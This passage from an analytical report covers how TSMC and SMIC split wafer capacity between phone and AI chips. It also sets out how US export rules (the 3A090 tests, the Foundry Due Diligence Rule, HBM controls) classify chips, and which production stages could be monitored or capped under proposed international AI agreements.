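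AI companies can afford an increase in wafer prices more easily than phone companies. Suppose a phone processor sells for $150 and an accelerator for $30,000. A wafer then supplies about $87,000 worth of phone processors or $530,000 worth of accelerators. A 15 per cent increase on a $20,000 wafer adds $3,000, which is 3.4 per cent of the phone company's revenue from that wafer but only 0.6 per cent of the accelerator company's. The accelerator company also has to buy HBM and packaging, but it could still bid much more for the wafer.

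TSMC considers long-term commitments as well as price, though. An advanced factory costs about $30 billion to build, and Bajarin says that factories running below 75 to 80 per cent of capacity lose money. Customers who commit to large orders years ahead reduce that risk. When Apple wanted TSMC to build 20-nanometre capacity for it in the early 2010s, Apple suggested that TSMC cut its dividend to pay for it. TSMC borrowed instead and put $10 billion into capacity for Apple.

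Kundojjala and colleagues say that for over a decade only Apple could fund leading-edge capacity in advance on this scale, and that NVIDIA now can too. Apple's purchase commitments to all its manufacturers, not only TSMC, reached $71 billion in 2022 and were $56.2 billion in 2025. The amount each customer prepays TSMC for wafers is not public. The practice is spreading to memory, and Epoch AI reports that customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines.

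NVIDIA's share of TSMC's revenue has grown quickly. Kundojjala and colleagues put Apple's share at 20 per cent in 2025, down from a peak of 25 per cent. Bajarin expected NVIDIA to reach 22 per cent in 2026, or about $33 billion, and Apple 18 per cent, or about $27 billion. His growth rates imply that each company spent about $22 billion in 2025, so Apple's spending is still rising. He expected Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, to rise from TSMC's seventh-largest customer to its fourth-largest.

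TSMC has good reasons to keep both kinds of customer. AI companies bring faster growth and buy expensive packaging, while Apple's orders are easier to predict. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, told investors in January that he believed AI demand was real but that the industry's history of booms and slumps made him nervous. If AI orders fell sharply, TSMC would need phone companies to fill its factories.

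Smaller customers have less influence over how TSMC divides its capacity. Maruccia, in *TSMC's 3nm capacity is now reserved for its biggest customers only*, relays a report that much of TSMC's N3 capacity goes to Apple and NVIDIA, while Intel and AMD get less and Broadcom has had trouble expanding production. The division can change within months. Chen reported in September 2026 that Amazon's chip subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, had obtained more N3 capacity after starting production of more AI chip designs. Companies that make AI chips therefore compete for wafers with one another and with phone companies.

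### Huawei's choice at SMIC

Huawei orders both its Kirin phone processors and its Ascend accelerators from SMIC, so it partly decides how SMIC's capacity is split between phones and AI. US rules prevent Huawei from ordering these chips from TSMC instead, whereas other Chinese phone brands can buy processors from Qualcomm and MediaTek.

A rough calculation shows the trade-off between phone processors and accelerators. If SMIC has 0.5 flaws per square centimetre, the density used earlier for a new process, a wafer would supply about 390 flawless phone dies of 100 mm². The same wafer would hold 83 accelerator dies of 650 mm², roughly the reported size of the Ascend 910B's. About 23 of those would work if only 40 per cent of each die had to be flawless. Huawei would therefore give up about 17 phone processors for each working accelerator die, and twice as many for an accelerator with two dies.

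HBM limits how many wafers Huawei can usefully switch to AI. The Ascend 910B has four HBM stacks, according to Epoch AI, so the 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped to Chinese companies in December 2024 would be enough for 1.75 million accelerators. In this example, those would take about 78,000 wafers, which could otherwise make 30 million phone processors. Huawei could make fewer accelerators if other Chinese companies received some of the memory. Without a new source of HBM, more Ascend dies would be of little use once the stock runs out, and Huawei would do better to use the wafers for phones.

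Outsiders can't use Epoch AI's method to measure how Huawei divides its SMIC wafers between phones and AI chips, because SMIC doesn't report revenue from its 7-nanometre-class process separately. The supply of Chinese HBM may be a better indicator. If CXMT, the Chinese memory maker, raises its low HBM yields, Huawei will have more reason to shift wafers from phones to AI chips.

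## Classifying a chip under US export rules

A law that restricts AI chips but not phones has to define an AI chip. The most detailed definition in force is entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the US list of goods that may need an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the list. BIS's authority extends to chips made in Taiwan or South Korea. The United States claims control over foreign products made with American software, technology or equipment, even if they never enter the United States, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*.

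### Speed, density and purpose

The main test is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) defines it as

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length of the numbers.

Datasheets normally count each step as two operations, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed times the number of bits. The exporter has to use the precision that gives the highest result, ignore any gain from skipping zeros, and add up all the processing units on the chip. NVIDIA's H100 does 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

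989 × 16 = 15,824.

On 8-bit numbers the H100 is twice as fast, which gives practically the same TPP.

Performance density is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. The area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon surface and are standard on advanced processes. The H100's die measures 814 mm², so its density is about 19.4. The entry combines both measures.

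| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The density test makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting an accelerator into smaller chips. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of only about 3,960, but its density would still be 19.4, which would put it in 3A090.a.

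In October 2023, US export rules replaced a test of connection speed with one of performance density, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Connection speed separates accelerators from consumer chips well, but the legal threshold was easy to get around because NVIDIA could sell China an accelerator with slower connections and the same arithmetic speed.

The last test is whether the chip is "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". A chip that is neither designed nor marketed for that use falls outside both parts of the entry if its TPP is below 4,800. The next table applies all three tests.

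| Chip | Speed, in trillions of operations per second | TPP | Density | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A20 Pro's Neural Engine | About 70, precision not stated | 560 at 8 bits, 1,120 at 16 | Die area not published | Outside the entry |
| H20 | 148 at 16 bits | 2,368 | 2.9 | Outside the entry |
| RTX 5090 | 1,676 at 4 bits | 6,704 | 8.9 | 3A090.a, with exceptions for gaming cards |
| H100 | 989 at 16 bits | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
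| Blackwell Ultra | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | About 37 | 3A090.a |

The phone chip is far below the relevant limit of 4,800. Its graphics and CPU cores add to the Neural Engine's figure, but the whole chip would need to perform 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits to reach that limit. Density alone would be a poor test for phones. If the A20 Pro's die measures 100 mm², the Neural Engine alone gives it a density between 5.6 and 11.2, which may be higher than the RTX 5090's.

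The RTX 5090 has a TPP over 4,800, so it belongs in 3A090.a even though people buy it for games. Exporters can use two licence exceptions for such cards. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) reports that in 2024 exporters had to notify BIS and wait 25 days before shipping to China and other countries under US arms embargoes, but did not need to give notice for a further group of countries. NVIDIA also made a slower card for China, the RTX 5090 D, which has a TPP of 4,750 once the doubling for skipped zeros is removed from its advertised speed of 2,375 trillion operations per second at 4 bits.

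The H20, an accelerator for the Chinese market, was just as close to the thresholds. Its TPP is just under 2,400 and its density just under 3.2, so it avoids both parts of 3A090.b. But its fast HBM, which TPP does not measure, made it much more useful for running models than its classification suggests. In April 2025 the US government required an export licence for it anyway.

### Why a foundry cannot apply these tests

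A foundry knows the area of every die it makes, but it has no simple way to check the chip's speed. As the RTX 5090 showed, the foundry can't tell from a layout how many units the customer will switch off or what clock speed it will set. BIS also notes that a foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's confidential design file. The foundry also can't observe how the customer will market a chip that doesn't exist yet.

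Packaging makes chips harder to classify. Until 2025, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. A customer could order dies just below that number and hire another firm to join several in one package. BIS also concluded that some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the TPP limit on their own.

The best-known failure involved Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. John Moolenaar (2026), chairman of the House Select Committee on China, recounted the case in an August 2026 letter to BIS. In October 2024 the teardown firm TechInsights found that TSMC had made a computing die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C processors, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. Sophgo had ordered about $500 million of wafers as if for its own products, and the dies went to Huawei. Sophgo has denied doing business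 with Huawei. TSMC faces a possible penalty of $1 billion.

Moolenaar says that Huawei obtained millions of dies this way, which is consistent with the sum of $500 million. If a 7-nanometre wafer cost about $10,000, that sum would buy 50,000 wafers. With 83 dies of 650 mm² on each wafer, that makes about 4 million dies, before subtracting defective ones. TSMC made the wafers and could measure the dies, but it relied on the customer to tell it how they would be used.

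### What the foundry has to check instead

BIS responded with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which took effect on 16 January 2025 and required compliance from the end of that month. The rule relies on the process node, which a foundry always knows. A foundry or packaging firm that wants to export a logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, or any logic chip with non-planar transistors, must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres.

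Nearly every recent phone and laptop processor meets this description, so the rule depends on the ways out. Note 1 to 3A090.a gives three:

- **The designer's attestation.** An approved or authorised designer provides a datasheet or statement of the chip's TPP and performance density that puts it outside 3A090.a.
- **The foundry's count.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, Macau and the other embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
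- **The packaging firm's count.** An approved OSAT packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

For packages without HBM, the limit on the two counts rises to 35 billion transistors for exports completed in 2027, and to 40 billion for those in 2029 or later. Before 2027, the limit is the same with or without HBM. The rule gives no separate figure for 2028. Read literally, one paragraph also requires firms to presume that packages below the limits are controlled, but BIS's explanation, published with the rule, makes clear that it meant packages above them.

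The transistor count covers all the advanced logic dies in the final package, so splitting a design into smaller dies doesn't keep it under the limit. The foundry can estimate the count quickly by multiplying die area by the most transistors the node can fit per square millimetre. This often overestimates the count, but if the result is under the limit, the foundry doesn't need to do anything more. In close cases, it can run design software on the layout file to count the transistors.

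At 200 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly the density of MediaTek's Dimensity 9500, a 150 mm² die reaches the 30-billion-transistor limit. That is the size of a basic Apple laptop chip. On an older process with 30 million transistors per square millimetre, even a die at the reticle limit would have only about 26 billion.

BIS initially approved 33 designers, including all eight firms compared earlier, from Apple to NVIDIA, as well as Broadcom and Marvell. The 24 approved packaging firms include TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Intel and Samsung.

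A designer outside the list can be "authorised" if its headquarters are in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that BIS trusts, mostly US allies, and it has no parent company in China, Macau or another embargoed country. It must also give the foundry information about itself and its chips. The foundry passes this to BIS in a quarterly report that lists each 3A090.a product and the quantity sold. The foundry also completes a questionnaire about the customer, which covers warning signs such as a freight company named as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be paying too much.

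Foundries don't have to send these reports for approved designers. BIS therefore gets regular production figures for small and new accelerator designers, but not for NVIDIA or Broadcom, whose volumes are far larger.

### Three orders under the rule

A phone chip such as MediaTek's Dimensity 9500 passes easily. Kurnal estimates that it has 27.3 billion transistors, and MediaTek is an approved designer, so its datasheet is enough. Without the datasheet, TSMC or an approved packaging firm could attest to the count. But the estimate is only slightly below the 30 billion limit. The die measures 136.1 mm², so if the node could fit more than about 220 million transistors per square millimetre, the quick estimate would exceed the limit and the foundry would have to count from the layout.

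Whether a chip needs an export licence can depend on who designed it. Apple's M3 Max, a large laptop chip, has 92 billion transistors and no HBM. That is more than double even the 2029 transistor limit, so no company could clear it on transistor count. Apple can clear it by stating its TPP, but if a company unknown to BIS ordered the same die, the foundry would need a licence to export it. The Neural Engine in the newer M4 Max contributes at most 608 to that chip's TPP. To reach 4,800, the rest of the chip would need to perform another 262 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, more than the RTX 5090's 209.5 trillion at that precision.

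Suppose an unknown firm outside the trusted countries orders a 650 mm² accelerator die on a 7-nanometre process. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, the die has about 59 billion transistors, which is too many, and the firm's own statement about the die's speed is not accepted. If the firm ordered four 160 mm² dies instead, each would have 14 billion transistors, fewer than many phone chips, but the packaging firm would have to count all four dies together. If the customer sent the dies to an unapproved packager, nobody could make the attestation.

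| Order | Designer's attestation | Transistor count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensity 9500 | Accepted | Under 30 billion | Presumption overcome |
| M3 Max | Accepted | Too high | Presumption overcome |
| Unknown firm's accelerator | Not accepted | Too high | Treated as 3A090.a |

A chip could pass the transistor count and still have a TPP above 4,800. The H100 has about 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,824, or 198 per billion transistors. A chip with the same mix of circuits and just under 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,900. It could also carry HBM, because the 30-billion limit applies with or without it. BIS considers it very unlikely that a chip below the limit is an advanced AI chip. That reasonably describes what designers sell today, but a firm trying to evade the rule could design a chip to fall just under the limit, much as NVIDIA legally designed the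 H20 to stay within export limits.

### What the industry objected to

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents most US chip companies, asked BIS in March 2025 to exempt all chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, arguing that such chips are far too small to raise concerns about AI training. This is mostly right for a single finished chip. But an H100 die scaled down to 10 billion transistors would have a TPP of nearly 2,000 and a performance density of 19.4, enough to fall under 3A090.a, and a customer could join several such dies. The association anticipated this and offered to limit the exemption to chips without HBM or a comparable feature, such as connections for joining dies. With that limit, the exemption looks fairly safe, and it would spare companies the paperwork for many simple chips.

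The association also asked for an exemption for multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of prototypes. Each customer usually gets a few hundred dies. As a fallback, it proposed a limit of 600 loose dies or 10 wafers per customer for each production run. Six hundred H100-class dies would make a small cluster, but a customer could order again in the next run, so BIS would also need a yearly limit.

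Two of the complaints are about how transistors are counted. Designers fill empty areas of a die with dummy transistors that do nothing, because an even pattern etches and polishes better. The association wants BIS to leave them out of the count. This matters most for chips near the limit. If dummies added 10 per cent to the Dimensity 9500's estimated total, the chip would have just over 30 billion transistors.

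The other complaint is that the attestation is due too early. If the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry needs the packaging firm's attestation before it ships the wafers. The packaging firm hasn't made the package by then, so it can attest only to the planned design. The association asked BIS to drop the requirement for shipments to approved packaging firms. Dropping it would remove the check at the point where the dies leave the foundry. BIS could instead accept an attestation to the plan and require a second one after packaging.

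The association also wanted subsidiaries of approved firms to count as approved, and it wanted an exemption for test chips that foundries make to check their own processes.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, argues that the rule reaches well beyond AI. An ordinary chip can be delayed because no acceptable party is available to vouch for it. The paper also cites reports that TSMC stopped shipping orders to China for packaging, even to plants owned by approved firms.

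BIS gave practical reasons for accepting this drawback. A foundry can verify the node immediately and check the transistor count with the packaging firm, but for TPP it has to rely on the customer, who may be lying. Only a few companies can make these chips, so BIS can collect information from them instead of from hundreds of designers. Designers in the trusted countries account for the vast majority of the foundries' revenue and could continue without a licence. BIS expected the whole January 2025 rule to lead to only 375 more licence applications a year.

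### Controls on HBM

US controls on AI hardware originally covered only processors. BIS extended them to memory in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The entry for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 3A090.c, covers memory with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre of its stack or package. Exporters need a licence to send it to China, Macau or another embargoed country.

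This test clearly separates AI memory from consumer memory. An HBM4 stack with 2,048 GB/s of bandwidth and an area of about 121 mm² reaches 17 GB/s per square millimetre. A phone's LPDDR5X package, with 76.8 GB/s, would have to be smaller than 38 mm² to exceed the limit, and a gaming card's GDDR7 chip smaller than 64 mm². Ordinary packages of both kinds are well over 100 mm². The rule also covers stacks that don't follow the official HBM standard, so a maker cannot avoid it by changing the name or interface. HBM already inside an accelerator falls outside 3A090.c, because the tests for processors apply to the whole package.

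The controls on equipment for making memory are much less precise. BIS restricts supplies to Chinese factories that make "advanced" DRAM, and in January 2025 it widened the definition. DRAM now counts as advanced if it has memory cells smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, stores more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or has more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die. A high number of vias indicates stacked memory. The other two criteria concern the density of the memory cells, which is similar in HBM and in the memory used in phones and PCs. The controls therefore make it harder for a Chinese company such as CXMT to expand production of either.

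### After the AI Diffusion framework

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule was published alongside the much larger AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and required a licence, with exceptions, to export 3A090.a chips anywhere in the world. The foundry rule relied on that worldwide requirement, because a foundry's presumption that a die belongs in 3A090.a has little effect unless 3A090.a chips need a licence for the die's destination.

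In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Foundries could then argue that they no longer needed a licence to ship an unknown designer's dies to a country such as Singapore. Moolenaar wrote in his letter that, as far as the House Select Committee on China knew, TSMC and other foundries were still following the foundry rule. He asked BIS either to confirm that the requirement still applied or to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and write a new rule for foundries.

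In a rule effective from 19 November 2026, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion framework, including its country tiers and a control on trained models. In its place, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foundry or packaging firm now needs a licence, whatever the destination, to export a 3A090.a chip for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised.

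The new rule also bars many designers from the two routes that depend on counting transistors. It affects designers that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or any country in three groups that BIS considers risky, which include China. These designers generally have to be approved or authorised themselves. A design office in Singapore can therefore lose both routes even if its parent company is American, which makes the industry's question about subsidiaries more pressing.

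This is a major change for Chinese designers of ordinary phone chips. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a 2025 phone processor made on TSMC's N3 lines, has about 19 billion transistors. Under the original rule, TSMC or an approved packaging firm could clear such a chip by counting its transistors, and CSIS had advised Chinese designers to use this route. Companies headquartered in China cannot become approved or authorised, so the foundry now has to treat a successor to the XRING O1 as a data-centre chip and apply for a licence. BIS could still grant one, but a rule on AI compute now applies to a phone chip because of its designer's nationality, even though nothing about the chip suggests it is meant for AI.

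Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israel is not among the countries whose designers can be authorised, so an Israeli company with an advanced AI chip faces immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved it.

Authorised status is also about to become temporary. Originally, qualifying designers could use it until 13 April 2026 before having to apply for approval. In April, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process applications. After that, the status lasts only 180 days from the application. A designer that applies on the last day has until the end of June 2027 to get approval, and if BIS takes longer, the foundry may have to count transistors instead.

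Checking who owns a designer remains difficult. A separate BIS rule would extend the restrictions on blacklisted companies to foreign firms in which they own at least a 50% stake, but National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* reports that it is suspended until 10 January 2027. Even if the rule were in force, a front company with no visible link to a blacklisted firm would escape it.

The November rule also introduces TPP as a measure of a data centre's total capacity. Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives remote access to more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s or 1,790 RTX 5090s) to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Phones don't add to the total, because the control covers only chips and systems in the advanced computing entries. Gaming cards with a TPP above 4,800 are in those entries,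 so they could count.

### Selling the H200 without using up US capacity

BIS had already loosened one control in January 2026, before which it normally refused licences to sell accelerators like NVIDIA's H200 to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows it to consider each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The bandwidth limit corrects the omission that made the H20 look weaker than it was. The H200 qualifies for this review, with the same TPP as the H100 and 4,800 GB/s of bandwidth. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900, but Blackwell Ultra exceeds both limits.

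The exporter has to meet several conditions. The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau must not exceed half the total TPP of that product received by US customers. The buyer must screen its own remote users, and the chips cannot go to military users. An independent US laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, and the testing must take place in the United States. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so H200s made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China.

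The most unusual condition requires the exporter to certify that the sales will not delay orders from its US customers or divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make chips on a similar or more advanced node for users in the United States. The wording isn't limited to AI chips, so, read literally, it also protects foundry capacity for the chips in iPhones and laptops sold there.

NVIDIA would probably struggle to prove this, because TSMC decides how to divide its wafers and NVIDIA doesn't know what other customers would have done with the capacity. With the yields used earlier for the B200, 700,000 new H200s would take only about 20,000 processor wafers, roughly 0.5 per cent of the world's output of 3- to 5-nanometre wafers in 2025. As noted earlier, the H200s' use of HBM would affect other buyers more, and "foundry capacity" does not obviously cover memory factories. The promise not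 to delay US orders partly addresses this, since a shortage of HBM could delay NVIDIA's other products. But it covers only the exporter's own customers, so Google or AMD could lose HBM to an H200 order for China without NVIDIA breaking its certification.

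## Choosing the stage at which to monitor or restrict AI chips

A government that wants to count the world's AI accelerators needs to monitor a production stage that nearly all of them pass through. To limit their number without also restricting phones and laptops, it needs a stage that nearly all accelerators but few other chips pass through. No stage does well on every criterion. Wafer fabrication is the best place to monitor production, while high-bandwidth memory (HBM), packaging and finished chips are better places to restrict it.

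### Five possible control points

The 2025 shares in the table come from Epoch AI and cover only four US designers, so AI's true share is probably higher. The N3 share for 2026 comes from Chiam and colleagues. The last two columns are judgements.

| Stage | AI chips that pass through | Share of output that is AI | Firms and sites | Ease of substitution | Cost of a limit to consumer electronics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
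| Design | All | Very small (TSMC made 12,682 products in 2025) | Dozens of designers, three main software suppliers | Easy, since another firm can take over the work | High if it restricts design software |
| Wafer fabrication | All | About 10% of 3–5 nm wafers in 2025, just under 60% of N3 in 2026 | Four main foundries, few sites | Very hard, since a new factory takes years | High |
| HBM | Most leading accelerators | About 90% by value in 2025 | Three main makers, with CXMT starting | Possible, usually at a loss of speed or capacity | Low, possibly a benefit |
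| Packaging | Most leading accelerators | About 87% of CoWoS in 2025 | TSMC, with ASE, Amkor and Intel expanding | Getting easier | Low |
| Finished chips | All | Nearly all, if gaming cards are classified correctly | Few sellers, thousands of sites | Hard to replace, but easy to smuggle | Low, except for gaming cards |

The design stage is useful for identifying what a chip is, but poorly suited to blocking its production. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that suppliers of chip-design software could help limit their tools to legitimate organisations doing permitted work. However, phone-chip designers use the same tools, and a finished layout is a file that anyone can copy. Turning that file into chips requires a factory, so the factory is the stronger control point.

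Wafer fabrication is the hardest stage to avoid. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote in November 2025 that probably only two or three plants supported the TSMC process used for most AI chips. The drawback of intervening at this stage is that the same plants also make many other chips.

Finished chips are easy to classify but hard to find once installed. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could identify many of the other owners but would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary cooling equipment. Monitoring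 production can prevent more chips from being hidden, though it can't find those that already are.

### What a 20 per cent cut would take from AI and from other products

If a government ordered a 20 per cent cut in output at one stage, and every customer lost the same share, the supply of AI chips would fall by 20 per cent whichever stage it chose. The loss to other products would depend on how much of that stage's output they use.

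On the 2025 figures, a 20 per cent cut in 3- to 5-nanometre wafers would remove about 766,000 wafers, of which 77,000 would have been used for AI chips and 689,000 for other products. The AI wafers could have made about 1.4 million B200s. If the other wafers had all been used for 100 mm² phone processors, with 580 good dies per wafer, they could have made 400 million, or nearly 300 for each B200. Many of those wafers would have been used for PCs, servers and networking instead, but the loss of other products would still be very large.

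A cut in CoWoS packaging would remove 129,000 wafers, including 112,000 that would have gone to AI. A cut in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would remove $7 billion worth of memory, including $6.3 billion worth that would have gone to AI.

Customers would not share the loss evenly if they could bid for the remaining output. AI companies can usually pay more, so the table also shows the case where they outbid everyone else. The figures are losses per 100 units of the original output.

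| Stage and year | Even cut: lost by AI | Even cut: lost by others | AI outbids: lost by AI | AI outbids: lost by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 nm wafers, 2025 | 2 | 18 | 0 | 20 |
| CoWoS, 2025 | 17.4 | 2.6 | 7 | 13 |
| HBM, 2025 | 18 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| N3 wafers, 2026 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| N3 wafers, 2027 | 17.2 | 2.8 | 6 | 14 |

Using Epoch AI's higher estimate of AI's wafer share for 2025, 12 per cent, changes the result little. The even cut would then take 2.4 units from AI and 17.6 from others. The N3 figures are less certain because they are forecasts and count more kinds of chip as AI.

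If the 2027 forecast is right, a cut in N3 spread evenly across customers would be almost as well targeted at AI as a cut in CoWoS. But if AI companies outbid the phone and PC companies still on N3 and the other non-AI customers, those customers would lose half their wafers in 2026 and all of them in 2027. Even without a cut, N3 prices are already rising, by up to 15 per cent according to TrendForce. That would add up to about $5 to the cost of a phone processor, assuming a $20,000 wafer with 580 good dies.

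A general cut in wafers is therefore a bad way to limit AI. In 2025 a government could have cut the supply of wafers for AI by a fifth, and the total by only 2 per cent, if it had told the foundry which orders to reduce. The foundry would first have had to identify the AI orders.

A limit on HBM or packaging could even help makers of phones and PCs. HBM takes roughly 22 to 28 per cent of the world's DRAM wafers in 2026, so a 20 per cent cut in HBM would free 4 to 6 per cent of all DRAM wafers. Memory makers could then produce about 6 to 8 per cent more ordinary memory, although cloud companies might buy much of it for their servers. If AI companies could package a fifth fewer accelerators and ordered a fifth fewer N3 wafers for their systems, other customers would have 52 of every 100 N3 wafers in 2026 instead of 40. The AI companies might stockpile dies instead, as NVIDIA did in 2023, but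 they would have little reason to if the limit were lasting.

### Watching production and limiting it

Proposals often combine monitoring production with limiting it, but mistakes do more harm under a limit. If an inspector mistakes a gaming wafer for an accelerator wafer, monitoring only produces an unnecessary record, while a production limit could keep gaming cards off the market. A government can therefore monitor a stage where AI chips are mixed with many others, but should be more careful about restricting output there.

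*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists ways to monitor and restrict chip production. Governments could watch for the construction of new factories, inspect existing ones, and use satellite images and electricity data to check that a closed factory stays closed. They could also cap the number of chips, allow only authorised designs, restrict machines and materials, or shut factories down. Enforcing any of these limits requires some monitoring, which can also be useful on its own.

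*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates physical inspection of chip factories as highly feasible within a year, using inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. Taiwan has most of the relevant factories, so it would have to agree, but its disputed status could keep it from signing a treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already allows international nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States, although it isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar arrangement might work for chips.

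Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six would track chip production and three would inspect factories, but only two would cap output. One of those two, the MIRI draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, is also the most detailed on production.

Under Article VI of the draft, an international technical body would monitor AI chips from the fabrication of HBM and logic dies through testing, packaging and assembly, until they were installed in declared data centres. Any factory the body couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China, as the first members of the agreement's Executive Council, could also cap annual production. The cap would allow enough chips to replace old ones and expand approved uses, but would keep countries from building up a stockpile to use if they left the agreement.

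*How to Catch a GPU*, from July 2026, supports much the same system. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that production monitoring would keep working even if dangerous AI came to need far fewer chips, because inspectors would track each chip from the start. Searches for hidden data centres would fail much sooner as the number of chips needed fell. In the worst case, they say, governments could halt production of new chips, because few factories, packaging plants and HBM makers exist. Their analysis leaves out commercial barriers, but the effect of a halt on other products depends greatly on the stage chosen. Halting all 3- to 5-nanometre wafer production in 2025 would have stopped about nine wafers for other uses for each AI wafer. Halting HBM production would have had nearly the same effect on leading accelerators and affected hardly anything else.

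In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett asks how governments can keep the option of restricting AI later. He recommends using export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep the supply chain concentrated. At a minimum, he says, the equipment should spread only to places likely to accept future inspections. He thinks new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold.

By that minimum standard, TSMC's expansion in Arizona would do little harm, because inspectors can visit several sites of the same company. A new producer in a country that refused inspections would be a greater problem. But concentrated production is bad for everyone who buys chips, as the memory shortage and the industry's exposure to a war in Taiwan show.

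The consensus among these proposals is weaker evidence than it seems, because Barnett, who also works at MIRI, bases his plan on the draft agreement, and Koopmanschap and Barten build on it too. Nobody has yet tried such a system in a working chip factory.

### Would monitoring leave other chips alone?

Scher and colleagues say that monitoring AI chip production would have relatively small effects on other products because AI chips are "easily differentiated" by their HBM and matrix units. Elsewhere in the draft they say that no "bright line" separates AI chips from other chips. Both statements can be true, because some chips are easy to classify and others are borderline. An inspector could easily tell an iPhone processor from a Blackwell Ultra, but a legal definition also has to work for gaming cards, large laptop chips and whatever companies design next, including chips meant to fall just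 outside it.

The draft partly avoids the problem by regulating groups of chips instead of individual chips. Its limit for unmonitored clusters is 16 H100-equivalents, measured by computing capacity or by memory. Chips count as a cluster if they are in the same place, have a fast enough connection to each other or work on the same task.

This works well for large data centres but gives odd results for consumer products. For the RTX 5090, the draft's two measures of computing capacity give different limits. It takes about 76 cards to reach the limit at 16 bits, but only 38 by TPP, the export-control measure. The memory limit is 1,280 GB, which 41 cards exceed. If regulators counted shared memory as accelerator memory, eleven M4 Max laptops with 128 GB each in the same office would form a covered cluster, and 107 phones with 12 GB each would also exceed the memory limit.

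Scher and colleagues clearly don't intend to regulate an office full of phones. They define AI chips as those designed primarily for AI, and chose the limit so that hobbyists would rarely reach it. But they also name NPUs (neural processing units, the small AI processors inside phone and laptop chips) in their definition and allow for other hardware that could be repurposed for AI. They leave the precise definition to an unwritten annex, which could exclude phones and ordinary laptops by name or count only chips above a minimum speed.

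Even if regulators monitor clusters, inspectors at the factory still have to decide which wafers to track. When gaming and professional cards share a die, the most practical answer is to track all wafers of that design until packaging and final assembly, and then stop tracking the gaming cards. This would add paperwork for NVIDIA's gaming business but wouldn't limit its sales.

Other parts of the draft could affect ordinary chips more than the borderline cases do. The technical body would monitor any facility that might produce AI chips, including the lines that make phone processors. Its inspectors would need to verify that orders for phone processors were genuine.

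The rules on equipment would go further by requiring the consent of both the United States and China for any transfer of equipment for making AI chips, even between countries in the agreement. The draft exempts equipment for other advanced chips, but the same lithography machine can make both kinds of chip. Either government could therefore delay a factory that mainly served phone companies, which would be harmful during a shortage.

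The technical body would also have to authorise and track chip sales to countries outside the agreement if the chips were made on 28-nanometre or more advanced processes, even if they were not for AI. This would cover almost every modern phone processor. The claim that side effects would be small is therefore convincing for counting chips inside participating countries, but much less so for the draft's controls on equipment and on trade with other countries.

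### Turning phone capacity to AI

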